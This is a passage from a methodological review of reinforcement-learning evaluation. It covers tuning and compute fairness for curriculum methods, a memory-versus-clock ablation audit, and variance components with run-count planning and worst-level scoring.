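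The tuning in this study favoured domain randomization, if anything. Rutherford and colleagues tuned PPO for domain randomization and then used the same PPO settings for every method. In JaxNav, they also used more runs to tune the rival curriculum methods (90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL) than to tune their own method, SFL (60). This makes SFL's win more convincing, but the ties between domain randomization and the older methods are less convincing because PLR and ACCEL might have done better with their own PPO settings.

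Compute is harder to equalize, because SFL plays many levels only to find out which ones are useful. A fast simulator can run these trial games quickly, with up to 25,000 in parallel. With one robot in JaxNav, a run took about 46 minutes for SFL and 42 for domain randomization, so Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer updates to bring its time down to ACCEL's. They didn't adjust for time with four robots, one of the settings where SFL did best. There, SFL took about 25 hours, 38% longer than ACCEL's roughly 18 hours on the same type of graphics card.

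The conclusion about domain randomization also depends on the range of the random levels. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs for each robot and method. Eight numbers describe each terrain, such as the slope and the height of the stairs, and moving all eight towards their values for flat ground makes the terrain easier. The table shows success rates for Go1, one of the robots. The random test terrain has a quarter of the full difficulty, and the shifted terrain consists of stairs, slopes, trenches and similar courses that no method trained on.

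| Method | Training terrain | Random terrain (%) | Shifted terrain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random, full difficulty | 34.9 | 30.2 |
| Easy randomization | Random, a tenth of full difficulty | 61.6 | 38.6 |
| Mixed randomization | Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 |
| PLR | Chosen from full difficulty | 45.9 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL | Easy at first, then chosen and edited | 53.7 | 45.1 |
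| Terrain curriculum | Harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3 | 45.8 |

ACCEL beats standard domain randomization by 18.8 points on random terrain, but it both chooses levels and starts with easy terrain. Easy randomization, which does not choose levels, beats standard randomization by 26.7 points and ACCEL by 7.9. If the study had included only ACCEL and standard randomization, ACCEL's lead would have looked like the benefit of choosing levels well.

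PLR draws on the same terrain as standard randomization but scores 11 points higher, so choosing which terrain to train on seems to help there. On shifted terrain, ACCEL beats easy randomization by 6.5 points and mixed randomization by 2.6. For Go1, the easy start appears to explain ACCEL's lead on random terrain, while choosing and editing terrain probably add something on shifted terrain. On three of the five robots, however, PLR had no clear advantage over standard randomization.

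Gilewicz and colleagues compared methods on five robots and four sets of test terrain, and counted a method among the best if it had the top score or was not significantly below it. Standard randomization was among the best in none of the 20 combinations of robot and terrain set, mixed randomization in 7, ACCEL in 11 and the terrain curriculum in 13.

Standard randomization probably did so much better in the study by Rutherford and colleagues because their agents could solve most of the random levels. On Go1, even the best method solved only 19% of full-difficulty terrain, so a robot that trains on such terrain at random spends most of its time falling over. Something similar probably holds for other kinds of randomization. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) varied how widely the physics of a simulation changed during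 training, and found that wider variation lowered scores for several algorithm-task combinations. The range is a hyperparameter of domain randomization, so comparing a method with a single untuned range repeats the mistake made with DQN in Lunar Lander.

The two studies also count compute differently. Gilewicz and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulated steps, including those used only to score terrain. ACCEL's Go1 agents therefore learned from only 786 million of their 1 billion steps, and their scores were still rising when training ended. Under the time-based rule that Rutherford and colleagues used for most of their comparisons, ACCEL might have had a larger lead. Steps are the better unit when each one is hard to collect, as on a real robot, and time is better when simulation is fast. A report that gives steps, updates and hours lets readers use whichever applies.

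Papers on newer curriculum methods continue to report gains. For example, *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) reports beating earlier methods in two of three environments. Given the results on Go1, a new curriculum method should have to beat randomization with a tuned difficulty range.

### Network size

Network size is easy to match across methods, but differences in size have a large effect on results. On Procgen, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that a small network used in Atari research almost completely failed to train, while wider versions of their standard network learned faster and generalized better. A method with a bigger network can therefore outperform others regardless of its other features.

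Matching network size may not be enough, because networks of different sizes can need different settings. When Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues multiplied the width of their network by k, they divided the learning rate by √k. Where matching is impractical, Patterson and colleagues suggest handicapping the new method, for example with a smaller network. If it still scores higher, its lead can't come from size, and the lead would probably be larger in a fair comparison.

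### Memory or a clock

One agent can have information that another lacks even when their networks are the same size and they see the same pictures. *Memory or a Clock?*, the 2026 audit of agents in XLand-MiniGrid, examines such a case. The agent moves on a 7 by 7 grid, sees only the 5 by 5 squares in front of it, and has to pick up a red ball within 32 steps. Since the ball is often out of sight, an agent that remembers where it has looked should have an advantage.

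In the audit, Rodrigo Reveron-Fonseca compared an LSTM, a network with memory, with a small memory-free network. The LSTM's memory is a set of numbers, its state, that it carries from one step to the next. Over 30 pairs of training runs, the LSTM found the ball in 84.0% of test episodes and the memory-free network in 58.9%. The LSTM did better in 29 pairs and tied in one, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to luck.

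But the LSTM was also almost four times as large, and it could count its steps. Counting helps because the reward for picking up the ball falls over time. At step t the reward is 1 − 0.9 × t/32, which gives 0.89 at step 4 and 0.21 at step 28. During training, the agent learns to estimate how much reward is still to come, and it uses these estimates to evaluate its actions. An agent that can't track time must give the same view the same estimate early and late in the episode, which makes its evaluations worse.

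Reveron-Fonseca then trained more agents to separate the effects of size, memory and knowledge of the time. Some received the step number as an extra input, labelled "clock" in the table. For another group, he set the LSTM's state to zero before every step, in both training and testing. These agents had as many weights as the normal LSTM but could carry nothing over from one step to the next. He then tested all the agents on 64 held-out maps.

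| Agent | Weights | Memory | Clock | Success on new maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | Yes | No | 95.0 |
| LSTM with its state erased | 11,367 | No | No | 67.0 |
| LSTM with its state erased | 11,495 | No | Yes | 91.5 |
| Large memory-free network | 11,401 | No | No | 65.1 |
| Large memory-free network | 11,399 | No | Yes | 91.7 |
| Small memory-free network | 2,919 | No | No | 61.9 |
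| Small memory-free network | 2,951 | No | Yes | 90.7 |

Erasing the LSTM's state lowered its score by 28 points, and the score fell in all 20 pairs of runs. Erasing the state removes both the agent's memory of the map and its ability to count. Giving the erased LSTM a clock restored 24 of the 28 points, although it still had no memory. A researcher who ran only the first ablation would probably attribute all 28 points to memory of the map.

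Before training any of these agents, Reveron-Fonseca had written down what would count as an advantage of memory. The LSTM had to beat the large memory-free network with a clock by at least 15 points, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The actual lead was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.0. It was significant but far below the threshold, so the audit counts the hypothesis as not supported. Without the threshold, it would have been tempting to report a "significant advantage of memory". (The plan was in writing but not on a public register.)

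The audit also splits the gap between the small memory-free network and the LSTM, which was 34.1 points in the ten runs that all these agents had in common:

- Enlarging the memory-free network adds 3.2 points, or 9% of the gap.
- Giving the large network a clock adds 26.6 points, or 78%.
- Replacing it with the LSTM adds the remaining 4.3 points, or 13%.

These shares depend somewhat on the order in which the changes are added. If the small network gets the clock first, the clock adds 28.8 points (84% of the gap) and the extra size only 1.0 (3%). Either way, the clock accounts for most of the gap. The last 13% could come from memory of the map or a better sense of time, and the audit doesn't show which.

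Reveron-Fonseca also found direct evidence that the LSTM tracks time. A linear formula fitted to predict the step number from the LSTM's state explained 84% of the variation in step numbers for trained LSTMs and 52% for untrained ones, whose state drifts over time anyway. The agent's current view did not help predict the step number.

More information didn't always help. An agent with a clock and the last four views found the ball in 74.2% of episodes, about 17 percentage points less than the agent with a clock and a single view. Perhaps it needed longer to learn from four times as many visual inputs. Extra information can lower a score when training time is fixed, so a poor result doesn't prove that an added input is useless.

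The audit covers one task, one learning algorithm and small networks. Reveron-Fonseca added three of the agents in the table after seeing some of the results: the large network without a clock, the erased LSTM with a clock and the small network with a clock. He also searched for a good learning rate for the large memory-free network but kept the default for the LSTM, which might have done better with tuning. A clock would probably matter less in tasks without a time limit or a shrinking reward. Still, it adds only one input, so there is little reason not to give one to the memory-free agents in any comparison of this kind.

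### Why removing one component at a time can mislead

Most ablation studies start with the complete method, remove one component at a time and treat each drop in the score as that component's contribution. This works if the contributions are additive. If two components can do the same job, removing either one changes the score little, because the other still does that job.

Memory and the clock are such a pair. The audit didn't test an LSTM with a clock, but if one had succeeded in 96% of episodes, removing the clock would lower the success rate by 1 point (to 95.0%), and removing the memory would lower it by 4.5 points (to 91.5%). A researcher who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both would lower the success rate by 29 points.

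To detect this, researchers need the scores of all four combinations. The interaction between components a and b is

I = S(both) − S(only a) − S(only b) + S(neither).

The interaction between two components is zero if their contributions add up, negative if the components overlap, and positive if each works better with the other. In the example, it is 96 − 95.0 − 91.5 + 67.0 = −23.5 points.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds two components to ACCEL's rule for choosing levels. Prediction error favours levels where a learned model is bad at predicting what happens next, and Co-Learnability favours levels that seem to make other levels easier for the agent. The table shows the average return of a simulated two-legged walker on six new terrains and the share of twelve new mazes solved. The maze score for plain ACCEL is calculated from the statement that the full method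 solves 22% more than ACCEL.

| Version | Walker (return) | Mazes (share solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component (ACCEL) | 49.67 | about 0.57 |
| Co-Learnability only | 62.19 | 0.60 |
| Prediction error only | 77.93 | 0.50 |
| Both components | 89.95 | 0.70 |

The walker results are too noisy to show whether Co-Learnability and prediction error contribute independently, overlap heavily, or depend on each other. Co-Learnability adds 12.5 points on its own and 12.0 on top of prediction error, an interaction of only −0.5. But each score is an average over five runs with a standard error between 11 and 18 points, which gives the interaction a standard error of about 27.

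In the mazes, removing prediction error lowers the score by 0.10, and removing Co-Learnability lowers it by 0.20. These drops total 0.30, but the full method beats ACCEL by only about 0.13. The components seem to depend on each other, so removing one also loses part of what the other contributes, and the sum of the drops overstates their combined gain. Prediction error alone scores below ACCEL. The differences are again small compared with the noise. Cho and colleagues conclude that both components are essential, which fits the two removals, but only the comparison with ACCEL shows how small their combined gain is.

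Ablations can also break the rule of equal tuning. In the maze experiment, Cho and colleagues kept every other setting fixed when they removed a component. This isolates the change, but the remaining settings may suit the full method better than the reduced one. Part of the drop in performance may come from poor settings, as DQN's low score in Lunar Lander did. Retuning the reduced version would show how much of the drop is due to the settings.

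Another approach is to replace a component instead of removing it. Rutherford and colleagues replaced the usual regret estimate in PLR and ACCEL with learnability, and put a regret estimate into SFL. Learnability improved the older methods, and SFL with learnability was the best combination. This is good evidence that the gain came from the scoring rule and not from some other difference between the programs, although these experiments had only three runs each.

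Learnability didn't improve results on every robot. Gilewicz and colleagues compared versions of ACCEL that differed only in their scoring rule. On random terrain, learnability lowered the success rate from 91.2% to 83.8% on one robot and raised it from 49.4% to 57.0% on Go1, though the scores on Go1 varied a lot between runs. A component's contribution can thus depend on the task as well as on the other components. Patterson and colleagues suggest adding a new component to two different algorithms and comparing each with its original version, which would reveal some of this dependence.

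Testing every combination of components doubles the number of versions with each component added. A method with five components has 2⁵ = 32 versions, or 160 training runs with five seeds each, while removing one component at a time takes only six versions and 30 runs. A workable compromise is to test all four combinations only for pairs of components that might do the same job, such as a memory and a clock.

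## Variation between levels, training runs and repeated tests

Even with good reference scores and a fair competing method, a method's lead can come from luck. The 30 small memory-free agents in *Memory or a Clock?*, the XLand-MiniGrid audit, differed only in their training seeds and played the same 64 maps. Their success rates averaged 58.9% with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points, so scores of 51% and 67% were both ordinary. Some of this spread comes from real differences between the agents and some from chance during the test. Separating the two matters because extra training runs, extra test levels and repeated tests each reduce a different part of the uncertainty.

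### Four sources of variation

Training runs can produce agents with different scores even when the setup is the same. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained 20 agents to reach any chosen square of an empty 8 by 8 grid, then tested them from every starting square to every goal. The grid has no randomness and the agents always took the action they rated highest, so a second test would have given the same scores. Their success rates still ranged from 26% to 67%.

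Cobbe and colleagues write that CoinRun levels "vary widely in difficulty", and the same is true of other Procgen games. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), agents trained on 200 levels of the platform game Ninja solved some levels early in training but never solved six or seven others, even though they had demonstrations to learn from. The screen doesn't always show how hard a level is. *Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning* (Singh and Zheng, 2020) estimated how much reward an agent could still expect from the same screen in 50 CoinRun levels, and the estimates fell into several clusters.

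Agents from different training runs may also do well on different levels, even if their average scores are the same. For example, one agent may have learned to search a room from the left and another from the right.

Finally, the same weights can score differently on the same level, which is called evaluation noise. Most agents choose their actions partly at random, so one attempt may succeed and the next fail. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) was an early study of this noise. It trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, ten runs each, and had each trained agent play its game 100 times. In Breakout, one algorithm's scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first stage of the game. In Q*bert, another algorithm's scores formed two clusters, and its mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores.

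For some games, Clary and colleagues found that all ten agents had much the same distribution of scores. A researcher who ran each agent for only a few episodes would have got ten different averages and might have attributed the differences to the training runs. Clary and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the distribution of scores instead of a single average. This takes little extra work because it requires no further training. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) similarly measures variability across training runs separately from variability across repeated attempts by one fixed policy. But neither study separates differences between levels from noise, which requires testing the same weights on the same level more than once.

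### A model of one test result

The audit does separate them. It treats the result of each episode as a sum:

y = μ + run + level + run×level + noise

Here y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and μ is the average success rate over all runs and levels. The run term is how far this training run is above or below that average, and the level term is how much easier or harder this level is than average. The run×level term is how much better or worse this run does on this level than the run and level terms would predict. The noise term is the remainder, which changes with every attempt.

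Suppose μ is 59%, a training run is 6 points better than average, a map is 30 points harder than average, and this run scores 10 points better on this map than expected. The agent then has a 59 + 6 − 30 + 10 = 45% chance of success on the map. A single attempt scores 0 or 1, and the noise term is the difference between that score and 0.45.

Each term has a variance, the average of its squared size, and these variances are the variance components. To estimate them, Reveron-Fonseca tested every finished agent three more times on the 64 maps, with new random draws for the actions. The estimates start from these repeats:

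- Three attempts by one agent on one map differ only through noise, so their spread gives the noise component.
- The average of the three attempts still contains some noise. After subtracting it, the part of the spread that neither the agent's overall score nor the map's overall difficulty explains is the run×level component.
- The spread of the agents' overall scores gives the run component, and the spread of the maps' overall success rates gives the level component, again after subtracting what the smaller terms contribute.

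Now suppose a researcher trains n_s runs and tests each of them n_r times on the same n_m levels. The variance of the mean score is

Var = V_run / n_s + V_run×level / (n_s × n_m) + V_noise / (n_s × n_m × n_r) + V_level / n_m,

where each V is a variance component. Each denominator is the number of independent draws of that term in the average. There are n_s runs, for example, but n_s × n_m combinations of a run and a level. The half-width of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 × √Var.

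### The memory-free agent as an example

The table shows the audit's components of variation for the memory-free agent. The last column gives each component divided by its number of draws when one training run is tested once on 64 maps.

| Source | Variance component | Share of the variation in one episode | Variance in one run's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.0032 | 1% | 0.0032 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 37% | 0.0014 |
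| Run×map | 0.0184 | 8% | 0.0003 |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 54% | 0.0021 |

The variance components add up to 0.2440, close to the 0.2424 expected from the agents' average of 58.7% in the repeated tests. The expected figure comes from the formula p × (1 − p), which gives the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

The training run an agent came from has little effect on its score in a single episode. Over 64 maps, noise and the run×map term largely average out, but the run term does not shrink, because all 64 episodes use the same weights. All 30 agents played the same maps, so map difficulty does not make their scores differ. The variance between their scores is therefore the sum of the run term (0.0032), the run×map term (0.0003) and evaluation noise (0.0021), or about 0.0055. Evaluation noise accounts for about 37% of this variance. For the LSTM, the network with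 memory, the share is 16%.

The 37% noise share is uncertain because, even with 30 runs, the 95% interval for the run component is 0.0012 to 0.0053. With the other components unchanged, the noise share would be 58% at the lower end of that interval and 27% at the upper end.

Repeated tests would therefore help a little, but only by reducing test noise. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, came to a similar conclusion for simulated robots that learn from images. They used a formula with one term for runs and one for test episodes to estimate the effect of testing each agent on 100 episodes instead of the usual 10. In the task with the most test noise, in which an arm reaches for a target, the standard deviation of the scores would shrink by about 16%. In a walking task it would shrink by only about 0.1%, because almost all the variation came from runs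 that had failed to learn.

### Why more runs do not settle claims about new maps

The level term V_level / n_m does not contain n_s. If all runs use the same 64 maps and those maps happen to be easy, every run's score is too high, and averaging over more runs does not correct this error. For the memory-free agent, the level term alone gives a half-width of 1.96 × √(0.0911 / 64), or about 7.4 points. The table shows how the whole interval changes as the experiment grows.

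| Runs | Maps | Tests per run | Half-width for these maps (points) | Half-width for new maps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 1 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 64 | 1 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 64 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| 300 | 64 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 64 | 10 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 512 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Ten times as many runs, from 30 to 300, narrow the interval for new maps by half a point. Eight times as many maps narrow it by 4.5 points and require no extra training. (The figures treat the components as known exactly, so they are too optimistic for three runs.)

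Repeated tests on the same levels can't reveal this problem, because the levels never change. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two language models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each gives the same answers every time, so retesting them would show no variation. But another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give different scores, since the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5.

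Procgen picks new test levels at random in each test unless the researcher fixes the selection. Keshari compared two networks on new Heist levels three times, using the same trained weights but a different draw of levels each time. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 depended on the draw. Keshari fixed all three draws in advance and averaged each run's results over them. He did not count the three tests as independent evidence, because they used the same trained agents.

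Testing each training run on its own set of maps would give a more precise estimate of performance on new maps without more episodes. When all runs share one test set, adding runs does not reduce the level term. If each of 30 runs had its own 64 maps, the average would cover 1,920 maps, and the level term would become V_level / (n_s × n_m). The half-width for new maps would fall from 7.9 points to 3.0. Generating levels takes almost no compute, so this design is usually possible. However, the runs could no longer be ranked fairly against each other, because some would have had easier maps.

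### What cancels in a comparison

When two methods are tested on the same maps, a map that is 30 points harder than average for both lowers both scores equally, so the level term cancels in a comparison on a fixed test set. If each method were tested on its own 64 maps, the term would count twice. Two methods with the memory-free agent's map component could differ by up to about 10 points through the choice of maps alone.

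The cancellation is complete only for claims about those particular maps. Some maps favour one method. For example, an agent with memory has an advantage on maps where the ball starts out of sight. Such differences are part of the result on a fixed test set, but they add another source of chance when the claim is about new maps. By the audit's calculation, estimating the gap between the LSTM and the memory-free network to within 5 points takes 21 pairs of runs for the 64 test maps, but 178 pairs for maps in general. A calculation from the published figures indicates that about 22 pairs should be enough for maps in general if each pair had its own 64 maps.

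Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same pattern in tests of language-model agents. Each model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions, and some models work better with some scaffolds than with others. They measured reliability as the share, from 0 to 1, of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. Most of the benchmarks they studied had only two or three scaffolds. Even an infinite number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, because extra tasks can't average out an advantage that comes from the scaffold, just as extra runs can't average out an easy set of maps.

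Sharing seed numbers helps much less than sharing maps. The audit pairs each LSTM run with a memory-free run that has the same seed, but this apparently doesn't reduce the variance of the difference between them, as it should if a lucky seed helps both networks. The published noise shares imply a variance between runs of about 0.0076 for the LSTM and 0.0055 for the memory-free network. If the runs were unrelated, the variance of the paired difference would be the sum of these, about 0.0131, and the actual figure is about 0.0134.

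Patterson and colleagues explain how two agents can get different random values from the same seed. Networks of different sizes use up different numbers of random values when their starting weights are set, so the values drawn afterwards also differ, including those for the environment. They advise using separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that both agents face the same conditions. Even then, the results may not be similar. Bjorck and colleagues started pairs of runs with identical weights and identical early experience, and the scores within each pair were almost uncorrelated.

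### How many runs a comparison needs

Before training anything, a researcher can estimate how many pairs of runs are needed to detect a gap. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference within one pair. With V = 0.0134 and a gap of 10 points (δ = 0.10), this gives 10.5, so 11 pairs. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. The table shows the audit's results for three ways of scoring a run.

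| Score | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap | 10-point gap, three tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success on the test maps | 43 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Average success during training | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "Acquired" verdict (yes or no) | 369 | 93 | 24 | 46 |

The study began with a three-seed pilot, which by this calculation could have detected only gaps in final success of about 20 points or more. The actual gap was 25 points, so the pilot was large enough, though no one could have known this in advance.

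The score with the smallest variance is not always the best one for telling two methods apart. Average success during training has the smallest variance and seems to need the fewest runs, but a 5-point gap in average success doesn't mean the same as a 5-point gap in final success. Both networks start near chance, so their averages over the whole of training are closer together. The LSTM's lead was 25.1 points in final success but only 5.8 in average success. Detecting these leads would take about two pairs of runs with final success and six or seven with average success.

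Learning curves are commonly summarized by whether the agent "acquired" the task. In the audit, an agent has acquired the task once it succeeds on at least 75% of 32 validation maps in two consecutive checks. Of the 30 LSTM runs, 26 acquired the task, while none of the memory-free runs did. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved versions of the LSTM agents with new random draws, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs. Evaluation noise accounted for about 76% of the variance in the verdict.

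When a run must reach a threshold to count as a success, one lucky or unlucky episode can decide the result, even if the agent's ability is the same. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of winning each attempt on every map and needs 24 wins out of 32 to pass a check. Its probability of passing is about 59% for one check and only about 35% for two consecutive checks.

Testing each run three times reduces the number of runs needed to detect a 10-point gap in the share of runs that acquire the task from 93 to 46. For final success, it reduces the number only from 11 to 9. Reveron-Fonseca recommends either not judging whether individual runs acquired the task, or using many runs and testing each saved agent several times.

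### Intervals from very few runs

These run counts assume that the variance is known, but most researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) show how wide the resulting confidence intervals can be in *CRAX*, a suite of simulated robot tasks with safety limits. The suite runs fast enough that they could train eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks. They then calculated the 95% confidence interval they would have had with fewer runs. On average, its half-width was about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

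The interval narrows quickly partly because two scores contain little information about how much scores vary. The standard correction multiplies the standard error by 12.7 with two runs and by 2.8 with five, instead of by 1.96. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that runs after the fifth add little on most tasks. The interval does narrow more slowly after that point, but a half-width of 22% is still too wide to separate two methods whose scores differ by 10%.

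The average also hides large differences between tasks. With ten runs, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on the three hardest. With 20 runs, it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks, because some agents never learned a useful policy.

A narrow interval from three runs can also be misleading. On two of the CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with 3 runs than with 20. The first three scores happened to be close together, and the next 17 runs showed that scores varied far more. A researcher with only the first three results could not have known this. The CRAX tasks don't test generalization to new levels, and the percentages average the reward and a separate penalty for unsafe behaviour, so these results don't indicate how many runs are needed in Procgen. But three runs can produce similar scores by luck in any benchmark.

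### Thousands of episodes from three agents

A large number of test episodes can make a small experiment look precise. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026), three trained agents played Craftax, a game set in generated worlds. Each agent played 1,024 worlds ten times, for a total of 30,720 episodes across the three agents. Their average returns were 46.94, 47.10 and 46.05.

The paper reports the uncertainty from the choice of worlds, a standard error of about 0.19 for each agent, separately from the standard deviation of 0.57 between the agents. It would be a mistake to average the ten attempts in each world and treat the resulting 3,072 values as independent measurements. That would give an overall mean of 46.70 with a 95% half-width of about 0.22. Treating each of the three training runs as one measurement gives the same mean with a half-width of about 1.41. A rival method that averaged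 47.5 would look clearly better under the first calculation, but the second would leave the question open.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for counting related observations as if they were independent. Its example is a million data packets from one run of a simulated wireless network: "You have one experimental unit, observed a million times." Similarly, all the episodes of one agent share the same weights. If training went unusually well, their scores overstate how well the method usually performs, and running more episodes doesn't correct this. In the formula for the variance of a mean score, adding levels or repeated tests doesn't reduce the training-run term, V_run / n_s.

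The remedy is to summarize each training run with one number and calculate the interval from those numbers. *PAVE* (2026), a study of robot control, averages the results within each of five runs per method, then reports the mean and standard deviation across the runs.

Using the number of episodes as the sample size is correct for a question about one particular agent. Estimating how often a trained agent will succeed takes many episodes on many levels, but it doesn't require training other agents with the same algorithm. A claim that one algorithm is better than another is also about the other agents each algorithm might have produced, so the number of training runs matters.

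### How far the audit's numbers carry over

The audit covers only one task, one learning algorithm and small networks, so its variance components may not apply elsewhere, and its figure of 11 runs for a 10-point gap isn't a general rule.

Other studies give some idea of how large the run component is. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of agents that learn from recorded data to reach goals, the average variance between runs was between 0.0025 and 0.0043 in four environments. These values are similar to the audit's 0.0032, although they presumably include some evaluation noise. The standard deviation of 0.13 in Dash's grid corresponds to a variance of about 0.017, about five times the audit's figure.

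The largest source of variation can also be one the audit doesn't include. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents on three batches of data, with eight seeds per batch, in each of three settings. Retesting an agent always gave the same result, and the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the training batch and from a remainder that neither batch nor seed explained. Running more seeds on a single batch would have missed much of the variation in that study.

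Variation between runs depends on the algorithm as well as the task. Bjorck and colleagues traced many failed runs to networks whose outputs had become so extreme that learning almost stopped. A few changes to the algorithm reduced the standard deviation between runs from 350.1 to 6.2 in the walking task, and reduced the average over 21 tasks to less than a third of its original value. A new method may therefore need a different number of runs from the method it is compared with.

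Reveron-Fonseca suggests estimating the components in a short pilot before choosing the number of runs, maps and tests. This should work well for noise and map difficulty, because even a few agents provide hundreds of episodes. It works less well for the run component, because each training run provides only one measurement. Thirty runs left that component uncertain by a factor of four, so an estimate from only three or five runs can be off by much more. A researcher who plans from a small pilot should allow for a run component several times larger than the estimate.

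## Average levels, hand-designed levels and worst levels

Suppose agent A has a 70% chance of solving each level, while agent B always solves the same 70% of the levels and never solves the rest. If each plays every level once, both score about 70%. The difference appears only when they play the same levels again.

| Measure | Agent A (%) | Agent B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 70 | 70 |
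| Levels solved at least once in five attempts | 99.8 | 70 |
| Levels solved in all five attempts | 17 | 70 |
| Average success on the worst 30% of levels | 70 | 0 |

An average of 70% supports the claim that one attempt at a random level from this generator succeeds 70% of the time. It doesn't show that the agent can cope with any level, as only A can, or that it will succeed again on a level it has already solved, as only B will. A is more useful if a failed attempt does little harm, and B is more useful if users can test levels beforehand and avoid the ones it fails.

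### Hand-designed mazes

In environment design, a program chooses or builds the levels an agent trains on. Researchers usually test these agents on a few fixed mazes, many of which come from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). The paper's method, PAIRED, trains a network to build mazes and two agents to solve them. The builder's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's, so an impossible maze gives it no reward.

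Dennis and colleagues tested the first agent in six settings. Two changed only the number of obstacles. A third, Four Rooms, had a layout that the random generator could produce but rarely would. People designed the other three (16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze) to be hard to navigate. Across five training runs with ten attempts each, PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%, while domain randomization solved neither. The 40% is ambiguous, as in the example above, because it could come from two agents that always succeed and three that never do.

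Later papers use larger sets. Cho and colleagues list solve rates for 12 mazes, averaged over ten runs. The table groups their results after 20,000 updates for domain randomization, ACCEL, PLR (a version that trains only on stored levels) and ADD (which generates levels with a diffusion model).

| Mazes | Domain randomization | ADD | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corridor mazes | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
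| Five labyrinths and mazes | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Five others | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| All 12 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

ACCEL is best on the labyrinths and worst on the corridors. The set has two corridor mazes, and there is no principled reason to include two rather than eight. With eight, and the same average score on each type of maze, domain randomization would beat ACCEL by 0.49 to 0.48.

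Rutherford and colleagues object to hand-designed sets of levels for two reasons. The choice of levels is arbitrary, so the score doesn't represent general performance. The sets also don't test a central claim of environment design, that it produces agents which can handle even the worst solvable levels.

Both objections seem right, but hand-designed mazes are still useful for testing agents on structures that someone considers important. A generator that scatters walls at random will almost never build a labyrinth, so even a very large random sample reveals little about labyrinths. Rutherford and colleagues accept that hand-designed mazes illustrate performance on tasks relevant to people. Hand-designed mazes are best treated as a few shifted levels, with a separate score for each.

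### Scoring an agent on its worst levels

As an alternative, Rutherford and colleagues propose the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success, which is the average success rate on the worst α% of levels. They calculate it separately for each training run:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Have the agent play each level ten times.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
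4. Have the agent play those levels again, and average only the new results.

At α = 100%, the score is the ordinary average. At α = 1%, it covers the agent's 100 worst levels.

The replay in step 4 is needed because results selected for being extreme are partly due to luck, which doesn't repeat. This effect is called regression to the mean. Agent A solves every level 70% of the time, so no level is harder for it than another. But if it attempts each of 10,000 levels ten times, it will by chance win three or fewer attempts on about 106 of them. Its "worst" 100 levels will therefore show a success rate of about 28%. When A replays those levels, it will win about 70% of the time.

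Fewer attempts per level make the error larger. Gilewicz and colleagues simulated 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and four episodes. The worst 25% of levels averaged 0.19 on the episodes used to select them and 0.49 on separate episodes. Agent B would show no such error because its results never vary. Without a replay, CVaR would therefore penalize inconsistent agents for bad luck.

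The replay doesn't remove every error. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on 100 of the 10,000 levels and a 70% chance on the rest. The true CVaR at 1% is 20%. With ten attempts per level, the 100 selected levels will include only about 71 of the hard ones, plus 29 ordinary levels on which the agent was unlucky. The replay will give about 0.71 × 20 + 0.29 × 70, or 35%. The score without a replay, about 17%, would be closer to the truth, but only because two errors partly cancel. Making 50 attempts per level in the first pass would separate the two kinds of level almost perfectly.

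### How the rankings change

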